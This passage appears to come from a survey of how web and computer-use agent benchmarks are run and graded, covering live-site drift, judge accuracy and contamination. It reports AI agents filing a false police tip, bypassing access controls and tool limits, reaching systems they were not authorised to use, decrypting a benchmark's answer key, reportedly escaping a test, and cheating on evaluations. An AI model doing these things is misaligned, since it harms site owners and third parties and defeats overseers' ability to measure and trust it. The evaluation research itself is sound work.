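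Later results on the same benchmark show how hard it is to compare live tests over time. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Princeton's HAL project ran SeeAct and Browser Use with 12 models. The best score was 42.3%, from SeeAct with GPT-5, almost 12 points above SeeAct's score in the original study. The newer model probably explains much of the improvement, but the websites may also have changed in the months between the tests, so we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

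Rerunning the old agent alongside the new one would help show whether the test has changed. If the old agent's score fell from 31% to 25%, the test has probably become harder, and the new agent's gain would be larger than it first appeared. A rerun costs money (one run of all 300 tasks cost HAL between $171 and $1,610 for the ten best combinations) and requires the old model to still be available. Few benchmark reports include such a control, and without one, small differences between live scores from different months mean very little.

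### When a test reaches other people

Repeating a live test also repeats its effects on the sites. Most pages can handle a few extra visits, but a form may send a message to somebody who has to read it. For this reason, GAIA avoids tasks that involve posting or booking. Even a goal that seems harmless can lead an agent to a form, particularly if the agent chooses its own route.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out the site's form and indicated that it might know something about one of the cases. The website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police, who learned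 of it only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later.

Anthropic described this type of behaviour and three others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company considers the impact of the known cases minimal and notified each agency involved.

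PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's findings, lists ordinary tasks: web search, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. This is a problem for benchmarks because a test that rewards only completed tasks gives an agent no credit for stopping at a barrier it should respect.

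In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It also thinks clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. Benchmark designers can write such instructions, but people often give vague ones in ordinary use, so the company also plans to rely on training and automatic safeguards.

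A test that is supposed to be offline can also reach real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. These were cybersecurity tests run without the usual safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often a web-browsing benchmark would cause such harm. But they show that designers need to check from outside the test environment that it is closed, because what the model has been told may be wrong.

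To look for similar cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. It found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more direct safeguard, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. University groups that run public benchmarks on live websites probably lack the resources to monitor on this scale.

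### Changing a closed world on purpose

Self-hosted sites and virtual machines solve most of these problems, but they can be too static. On the real web, an appointment time may change while the agent is booking it, and a good assistant should notice. Several projects from 2026 therefore make deliberate, repeatable changes to the environment.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, do this by changing a fact after the agent has seen it. They describe each change as

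ρ = (δ, τ, c, g),

where δ is the change to the data, τ is the event that triggers it, c determines what the agent is shown afterwards, and g ensures that the change happens only once. The trigger is the most useful part for repeatability. In their booking task, the clinic's website first shows the location of a session. The software changes the location only when the agent makes a later booking request. An agent that takes two minutes and one that takes ten therefore meet the change at the same point in their work. If the change happened at a fixed time, the slower agent might see only the new location and never face the difficulty.

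Before testing any agent, Kadu and colleagues check that the change affects only the intended record and that a simple script can still complete the task. They also run deliberately limited scripts, which should fail if the task tests for outdated information. After each run, they first decide whether the test worked as planned. If the agent never received the original location, they treat the run as invalid rather than as a failure, but they do count it as a failure if the agent used up all its steps.

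In the clinic task, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page gave no extra information. A reminder to check the original page, with a link to it, raised this to two. When the confirmation page showed the current location, Claude succeeded in 15. The difference between showing the location and giving the reminder was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for all the tests in the study.

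A second task used an insurance claim, where the right amount to approve is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

Suppose a customer claims $1,200, the deductible (the part the customer pays) is $200, and the insurer lowers its limit from $900 to $700 during the run. The correct amount is now $700, but an agent that relies on the old limit will approve $900. Opus 5 checked the policy again without a reminder and got all ten cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right on its own and nine when the approval page showed the current policy, though this gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

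Opus 5 surprisingly failed every unaided clinic task but passed every unaided insurance task, so a single test of whether an agent notices changes could be very misleading. However, the samples are small, and both tasks take place in one artificial workplace. EnvOS can also test only the changes its designers think of, whereas live websites change in other ways too.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, change the tasks between runs instead. Their system keeps the virtual machines and scoring rules fixed. After each round, AI agents study how the tested agents performed, then write harder or broader versions of the tasks and new checkers for them. The researchers want the benchmark to stay informative after the best agents have mastered its original tasks, and to cover more of the software's features. By their count, the OSWorld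 tasks for the core applications cover less than 20% of the available features.

Researchers began with 100 OSWorld tasks and produced four further rounds, each with 100 tasks derived from the originals. Five agents attempted every round. Their average score fell from 60.6 in the first new round to 47.5 in the fourth, while the average run grew from 27 steps to 39. The number of distinct software operations in the tasks rose from 127 in the original set to 464.

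The new tasks might target the particular weaknesses of the agents that the system studied. The researchers used only three of the five agents to guide the changes, leaving out Qwen 3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5. There is little sign that the tasks became harder only for the three guiding agents. From the first new round onwards, under the same type of checker, those three lost 11 to 17 points, while the other two lost 12 and 13. Between the original tasks and the last round, the guiding agents lost 31 to 35 points and the others 27 and 24. That larger gap could suggest some tailoring, but the comparison includes the switch from OSWorld's checkers to new ones that give partial credit.

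Researchers can save a round and rerun it under the same conditions, which avoids the uncontrolled changes of the live web. But a score of 50 in round four means something different from 50 in round one, so they must test a new agent and an old one on the same round to compare them.

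## How is success graded, and how often is the grade wrong?

A repeatable test can still give a wrong score. The checker may fail an agent that did the task (a false negative) or pass one that didn't (a false positive). The task itself may also be broken, in which case the agent does fail, but its failure tells us nothing about its abilities.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound benchmark. Outcome validity means that a run passes if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. False positives and false negatives violate outcome validity, and broken tasks violate task validity.

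### Three ways to grade a run

Answer matching compares the agent's reply with a key. It works well for a single number, such as the 90 patients in GAIA's clinical trial question, but sentences are harder to match. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly replied that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, but the checker failed it because the reply had to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

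One remedy, which WebArena uses on some tasks, is to accept any reply that contains the key. Zhu and colleagues found that this method ignores the rest of the reply, so an agent can pass with an answer that also contains wrong information. A reply of "It is not Acadia National Park" would also pass, unless the checker looked for negation.

State checks inspect what the agent left behind, such as a file, a setting or a database record, so they work well when a task can be done in several ways. In OSWorld's bookkeeping task, the checker can accept a correct spreadsheet whether the agent typed the amounts or wrote a script. But state checks can also reject good work if they look in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld, often because the checker searched for page elements whose names had changed. They estimate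 that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. That looks more like an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46, and the agent would have lost that much only if it could otherwise have passed every broken task.

A state check can also pass a failed attempt if it covers only part of the task. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a repaired version of WebArena, describes a task that required the agent to retrieve data. An agent that misunderstood this and only opened the right page would pass the original check, because it covered only the page.

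A model judge decides whether a run succeeded by reading its record, which includes the agent's actions and usually some screenshots. It can detect things that no designer wrote a rule for. In an example from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent was asked to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The paper's judge compared the agent's notes with the screenshots and deducted a point because the agent had written the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

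Judges that write their own list of requirements sometimes invent some, so an agent that does everything the user asked can lose points. In an early version of the same system, the judge invented requirements for a request to find a live music event and then songs by the artists. Judges also accept unfinished work. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but a GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

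### Experts against checkers and judges

The cereal example comes from AgentRewardBench, for which Lù and colleagues measured how often official checkers and model judges agree with experts. They ran agents based on four models through 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, including WebArena, AssistantBench and WorkArena. Six web-agent researchers then reviewed the 1,302 runs and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating the same actions.

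Of the attempts that the official checkers passed, 83.8% were real successes (their precision), but they passed only 55.9% of all real successes (their recall). All 12 model judges had a precision below 70% and a recall above 70%.

For every 100 tasks that the agents actually completed, the checkers recorded about 67 passes, 56 of them correct, and so understated success by a third. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree of the final page, recorded about 119 passes, 83 of them correct, and so overstated success by a fifth. Both the checkers and the judge passed some tasks that the agents had not completed and failed some that they had.

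The same pattern appears in the success rates on WebArena.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The checker missed a larger share of some agents' successes than of others', which changed the ranking. It placed Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The judge also placed Qwen2.5-VL higher, but because it counted far too many of that agent's failures as successes.

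Many of the judge's errors came from accepting what the agent had written. In one task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was slightly less precise when given both a screenshot and an accessibility tree than when given the screenshot alone. When the same judge reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

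The experts can also be wrong. A second expert who reviewed GPT-4o's runs on WebArena agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Rosset and colleagues later examined 30 of the runs that the experts had marked as successful and disputed eight, although they used their own definition of success. Thirty runs are too few to revise the overall results, but they suggest that the success rates based on the experts' grades are somewhat high.

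### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge alongside Online-Mind2Web, their live-web benchmark. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the requirements that the agent must meet, such as a restaurant's location and rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. The model decides whether the run succeeded, using the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

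Each step in WebJudge responds to a problem with older judges. One older judge looked only at the last screenshot, so it missed filters or dates that the agent had set earlier. WebVoyager's judge received all the screenshots, which can exceed a hundred in a long run, and the agent's final message. Xue and colleagues found that this message often contained false claims, which led to many false positives, so WebJudge doesn't read it.

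WebJudge, an automated grader based on OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with human verdicts on 85.7% of runs by six agents, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. The success rates WebJudge gave the agents differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points. A cheaper version, which used a small trained model to select the screenshots, agreed with people on 87.0% of runs.

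WebJudge agrees with human graders more closely on success rates than on individual runs, because opposite mistakes cancel out. For OpenAI's Operator, people recorded a success rate of 61.3% and WebJudge 58.3%, a difference of nine tasks out of 300. But they disagreed on about 49 tasks, so WebJudge must have rejected about 29 runs that people passed and accepted about 20 that people failed. Its success rates are accurate enough for a rough comparison of agents, but a developer who used it to find failed runs would often be studying runs that people had passed.

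The agreement rate also needs a baseline. SeeAct failed 69.3% of the tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people 69.3% of the time. WebJudge's 85.3% on the same runs is 16 percentage points higher, which is a smaller improvement than it first appears.

Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench runs. The o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0%, close to that of the official checkers. It was this precise because it was strict, and its success rates differed from the experts' by about as much as the checkers' did.

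### Judges in 2026

Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tried to reduce false positives with a more elaborate judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes its criteria before it processes the run, so it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion and analyzes the most relevant ones for each. It also grades separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for its work and still fail on the result.

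To test it, hired annotators graded 106 runs of Fara-7B, a small agent, on Online-Mind2Web. In this table, false positives are a share of the runs that people graded as failures, and false negatives are a share of those they graded as successes.

| Judge | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
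| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

With o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on only 64% of these runs, compared with 85.7% in its original test. The tasks came from the same benchmark, but the agent and the annotators were different. A judge's accuracy on one set of agents therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

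Using a stronger model made the older judges stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. On a second set of 140 runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut false positives from 45% to 10% but raised false negatives from 24% to 44%, so overall accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. The Universal Verifier had 1% false positives on this set, but its designers had used these runs to refine it, so the 8% on the other set is the fairer figure.

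The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. When the annotators saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the annotators had missed. But a confident explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, so some of the changes may have been mistakes.

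They then used their judge, the Universal Verifier, to regrade older benchmarks. An agent based on GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. On Online-Mind2Web, its score fell from 62.0% to 48.6%. The Universal Verifier marks many real successes as failures, so the true rates may well lie between the two judges' scores. Still, lenient grading probably explains part of the very high scores that companies reported on WebVoyager.

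The WebJudge method did better in another test. *StructAgent* (2026) used it with an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 150 runs. The verdicts matched on 129 runs, and the other 21 were seven false positives and 14 false negatives.

All of these judges depend on what the record of a run contains. A screenshot can include edited text that the agent never saved, while a saved file may not show whether a chart looks right. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the judge read files, query databases and take new screenshots of the machine after a run ends. The judge checks the agent's report of success against this evidence, and can abstain if it doesn't find enough.

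On OSWorld, this judge passed 13.9% of the runs that the official checker had failed, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary judge that read the record. The judge decided only 78% of the cases, and the 13.9% figure counts the rest as failures. The comparison treats the official checker as correct, so some of these "false positives" may be successes that the checker missed. In a separate analysis of recorded runs, Sun and colleagues gave another model cases in which their judge disagreed with the reference label, without revealing which verdict was which. The other model agreed with their judge 63% of the time.

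The October 2026 judge also graded recorded runs that people had labelled. It was right on 87.2% of the full set but only 70.4% of a harder subset, where the three older judges scored between 57% and 66%. Switching to a stronger model raised its result on the harder subset to 73.1%, which still left it wrong on more than a quarter of those runs.

### Repairing the checkers

*WebArena Verified* kept programmatic grading but tried to make it less brittle. It examined all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected faulty checks and removed the model judge that the original used for some answers. On the one agent it reports, these changes reduced false negatives by about 11%.

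The agent now has to return a structured answer that states what kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found. One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In ServiceNow's example, the agent writes "Jan" and "Feb" but "March". The checker converts the months to a standard form before comparing them, so it accepts the answer. The new checker also prevents a false positive on the retrieval task described earlier, because it requires the data as well as the right page.

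For other tasks, the checker looks at the requests that the browser sent to the website. This method depends less on page layout, and researchers can regrade an old run without starting the websites again. But it is designed for agents that use a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that works through websites' APIs and may complete a task without sending the expected request. Its developers had to build a different grading system to compare it with a browser agent.

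The repaired benchmark also has practical problems. For *Web$hell* (2026), researchers could run only 789 of the 812 tasks because they could not download the Wikipedia data that the others need. The "Hard" subset has also changed size, from 137 tasks in the original abstract to 258 in ServiceNow's documentation, so a score on it means little unless the version is stated.

Human reviewers still find many errors in the original checker's verdicts on newer agents. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on 165 WebArena tasks and reviewed every failure. They changed a verdict only on clear evidence that the agent had met the requirements. The checker had rejected between nine and 14 successes in each configuration, and correcting these verdicts raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Common causes were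 strict answer formats and correct changes that the final check missed.

The grading caused most of an apparent decline in GPT-5.5's score when it was allowed more steps. With the basic configuration, it scored 29.7% with a budget of 15 steps and 26.1% with 25 steps. After the review, the scores were 35.2% and 34.6%, a difference of one task.

Across the four configurations, Gan and colleagues overturned 47 of 468 recorded failures, or 10%. They did not review the passes, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

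### Errors in both directions

Zhu and colleagues did look for false positives. They turned their two conditions, outcome validity and task validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how designers report results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with outcome validity, seven with task validity, and all ten with reporting.

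A clear example of a false positive comes from τ-bench, the test with simulated customers. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket in a way the airline's rules do not allow. The correct response is to leave the database as it is, so an agent that does nothing also passes. These tasks make up 38% of the airline section, so an agent that returned empty replies scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

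WebArena's errors were smaller. Its answer matching accepted replies with irrelevant content, and its model judge accepted an empty reply on tasks where the right answer was "N/A". Together, these faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. This is compatible with the evidence that WebArena's checkers understate success, because the same benchmark can accept bad answers on some tasks and reject good ones on others. The net effect depends on the agent.

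To find such faults before publication, the checklist recommends that designers write a program that solves each task, which confirms that a solution exists and passes. It also recommends checking trial runs for odd patterns. An easy task that strong agents always fail may be broken, and hard tasks may have a shortcut if they are the only ones weak agents solve.

### A second look at 150 failures

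*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit across several benchmarks. It covers 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, 57 from three agents on OSWorld-Verified and 93 from the AgentRewardBench collection. The researchers spread the sample across agents and types of application, and used eight further runs only to refine their instructions.

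Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed all 150 runs, with access to the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. They classified each run as a real failure, a false negative, a broken task or unclear, and identified the cause of each real failure. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. For the other 46 runs, Dong and colleagues relied on the models' shared verdict.

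Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 (15.3%) were judged to be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Sixteen were false negatives (10.7% of the 150) and seven were broken tasks (4.7%).

| Benchmark | Runs | Real failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
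| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| **All** | **150** | **122** | **16** | **7** | **5** | **15.3%** |

The types of error reflect how each benchmark works. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five of a books forum's top ten posts that recommended a single book, but the answer matching rejected its reply. AssistantBench uses the live web, and one agent looking for a restaurant met an error on DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA on Google. On OSWorld, the checkers missed valid alternative solutions, and one task asked for the battery percentage although the virtual machine had no battery information.

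The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. With five wrong verdicts out of 23, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 42%, and with none out of 24, it could still be 10%. The overall figure also depends on how many runs the researchers took from each benchmark. However, the figure of 10.7% for false negatives is close to the 10% that Gan and colleagues found with a different agent and different reviewers.

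### Why the other agents failed

For each of the 122 real failures, the reviewers looked for the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

| First decisive mistake | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Going back to a failing plan without finding another | 20 | 16.4% |
| Violating the instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 | 7.4% |
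| Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Using a tool wrongly or reaching its limits | 6 | 4.9% |
| Planning around a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Failing to check the result properly | 4 | 3.3% |
| Losing information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

Dong and colleagues group these into problems with checking and feedback (39.3%), planning (35.2%) and carrying out actions (13.9%). In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The researchers suggest that a simple program could find many such runs by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, though they haven't tested one. It would have to allow for slow-loading pages.

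Dong and colleagues assigned each failed run a single cause, and bad clicks accounted for a small share. In the original OSWorld study, Xie and colleagues counted every failed run that included an inaccurate click, which came to more than 75% of those they examined. The agents and most of the benchmarks also differed, so the two figures do not measure how much clicking has improved.

### How far the reviewers agreed

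The two reviewing models agreed more on whether a verdict was wrong than on why an agent had failed. They agreed about the verdict on 92.7% of the runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, but their kappa for the causes was only 0.41. The ranking of broad causes is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

The two groups of people who reviewed 104 of the runs agreed on 85.6% of verdicts (kappa 0.59). People and models agreed less, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.32. These runs included every case on which the models had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Even so, the share of verdicts that a reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The confidence interval around 15.3% reflects the limited number of runs but not this disagreement between reviewers.

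When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten. Agreement between the two models also fell, from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.60. Publishing only text records therefore makes a benchmark's grading errors harder to find.

The audit's most important limitation is that it included no recorded passes, so it can't show how many passes were really failures. The 15.3% is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, not the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

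### What this could do to a score

Suppose an agent attempts 361 OSWorld tasks, and the checker records 217 passes and 144 failures. Its score is 217/361, or 60.1%. In the audit's OSWorld sample, 8 of 57 failures were false negatives and 2 of 57 came from broken tasks. Applying those rates to the 144 failures gives

144 × 8/57 ≈ 20 false negatives and 144 × 2/57 ≈ 5 broken tasks.

The 20 false negatives become passes, and the five broken tasks drop out of the total. The new score is

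(217 + 20) / (361 − 5) = 237/356 ≈ 66.6%.

This calculation illustrates how much grading can matter, but it can't be used to correct a real agent's score. With only 57 runs, the true rate of false negatives could be between about 7% and 25%, which would put the new score between 64% and 71%. The runs also came from just three agents, and another agent may fail on different tasks or solve tasks in ways that the checkers grade more or less accurately. Broken tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve, because their number is roughly the same for every agent.

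More importantly, the calculation assumes that all 217 recorded passes are real. If b is the share of passes that are false positives, the score becomes

(237 − 217b) / 356.

If b is about 10.6%, or 23 tasks, the score returns to 60.1%. In AgentRewardBench, 16.2% of the official checkers' passes were wrong. At that rate, 35 passes would be removed and the score would fall to about 57%, below the original. AgentRewardBench did not include OSWorld, whose checkers may be better or worse, so these studies don't show whether a recorded 60% is too low or too high. To find out, people would need to review a sample of OSWorld's recorded passes as closely as Dong and colleagues reviewed the failures.

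## Can an agent score well without doing the task?

An agent can give the right answer, or produce the right file, without using the ability the designers wanted to measure. It may have learned the answer in training, found the benchmark's answers online during the test, or passed the check without doing what the user asked.

| How the agent gets credit | How researchers can detect it | Does hiding the answers prevent it? |
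|---|---|---|
| It learned the answer in training | Take away its tools, or test it on new questions of similar difficulty | Partly: the key stays out of the training data, but the underlying facts don't |
| It finds the answer online during the test | Search the records of its runs for copies of the questions and answers | Only until somebody posts the answers elsewhere |
| It exploits a gap in the checker | Review its successful runs, or plant shortcuts that leave a trace | No |

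GAIA hides the answers to 301 questions but publishes the questions, so anyone can work out an answer and post it. Some other benchmarks keep the questions private too, which is safer, but testing a model through an API still sends the questions to the company that runs it.

### Answers learned in training

The simplest way to find out what a model already knows is to take away its tools. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models this way on four benchmarks, and on average they answered 38.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. They would score lower on a single attempt, and they had instructions to make their best guess when unsure.

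Two models with similar final scores can rely on memory to very different degrees. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% from memory and 73.0% with tools, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's net gain was about 62% of the questions it had missed without tools, compared with 51% for MiniMax M2.5, although the final scores make MiniMax M2.5 look slightly better at search.

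A correct answer without tools doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the model's training data. The model may have learned enough about the subject from other text to work out the answer, and the researchers argue that leaked questions alone do not explain their results. Developers can filter copies of a benchmark out of the training data, but they can't reasonably filter out every article that its questions depend on.

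The same researchers' new questions about recent events provide another check, because models could answer almost none of them from memory. On BrowseComp, agents finished a large cluster of questions within very few turns, as if confirming an answer they already suspected. That cluster mostly disappeared on the new questions.

The researchers also compared how 11 models ranked on different tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart but 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions. With only 11 models, part of that difference could be due to chance. The tests without tools are stronger evidence that memory affects the scores.

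### Answers found during the test

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns material from the benchmark itself that contains clues to an answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for it in three agents from the search company Perplexity, using three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which experts wrote; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved and flagged any page on Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, if its address contained the benchmark's name.

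The agents retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4% of GPQA questions. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in an uploaded copy, and submitted that one instead.

On HLE, one agent was more than 20 percentage points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the others. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because the flagged questions were a small part of HLE, the effect on the whole score would be at most about half a percentage point. That could change the order of two nearly equal agents but would not matter in most comparisons.

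The true rate of contamination was probably higher, because the method found only copies on one website with an obvious name. Search roughly tripled one agent's HLE score, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. The rest may have come from legitimate sources, copies elsewhere, or both. Restricting search to pages from before the benchmark's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, but the excluded pages may have contained copies or useful new information.

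Perplexity's agents may not have been typical. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews.

A later study looked for leaks on a wider range of websites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished three degrees of leakage:

- The search results include pages whose addresses suggest a benchmark or an exam site.
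- A page that the agent opens contains the question or its source passage, but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the answer.

They detected the first kind from web addresses, the second from the longest passage shared by the page and the question, and the third with a model judge. On one set of questions that people had also checked, the judge produced no false positives but missed about one leak in six.

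They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. It found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection that many exam-preparation sites have copied, but to fewer than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Commercial agents also found leaked answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, MedQA. These rates probably don't apply to GAIA or BrowseComp, because students have much less reason to post those questions online.

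Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. It matches the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on 149 HLE questions and its 20.8% on those with no sign of a leak. This comparison assumes that questions with and without signs of a leak are equally hard, and on MedQA the agent did worse on the questions with signs of a leak. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 HLE questions, which could raise its score by at most two points.

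Han and colleagues recommended BrowseComp as a better test for search agents than general exams like HLE, though they had not tested it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported problems with BrowseComp too. On two of the 1,266 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for a long time, raised the possibility that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp, and then found and decoded the protected answers. On nine other questions, it came across answers that had leaked onto public web pages. Anthropic reran the affected questions with more protection, and the overall score fell by less than half a percentage point.

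Although these cases hardly affected Claude's score, they show that encrypting the answers is not enough to protect them. Encryption stops an agent from finding an answer by accident, but it is much less useful against one that can recognise the test and write a program to decrypt the answers.

There is less evidence about GAIA. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project found agents searching Hugging Face for a benchmark instead of solving the task. The project also ran GAIA, but it analyzed the agents' records from four other benchmarks, so it did not show how often this happened on GAIA.

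The most extreme case came in July 2026. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Most benchmarks would never lead to this, but it means designers can't assume an agent will look for answers only on public pages.

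### Credit from a gap in the checker

An agent hacks its reward when it passes a task's checks but violates the task's intent. Even a simple agent can benefit from a gap in the checks without looking for one. The agent that returned empty replies, for example, passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. More capable agents can find gaps that the designers overlooked.

Audits in 2026 found that cheating was common on some agent benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a UK government study took banned shortcuts.

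If p is the share of tasks that an agent passes and h is the share of those passes that involve cheating, its score without cheating is

p × (1 − h).

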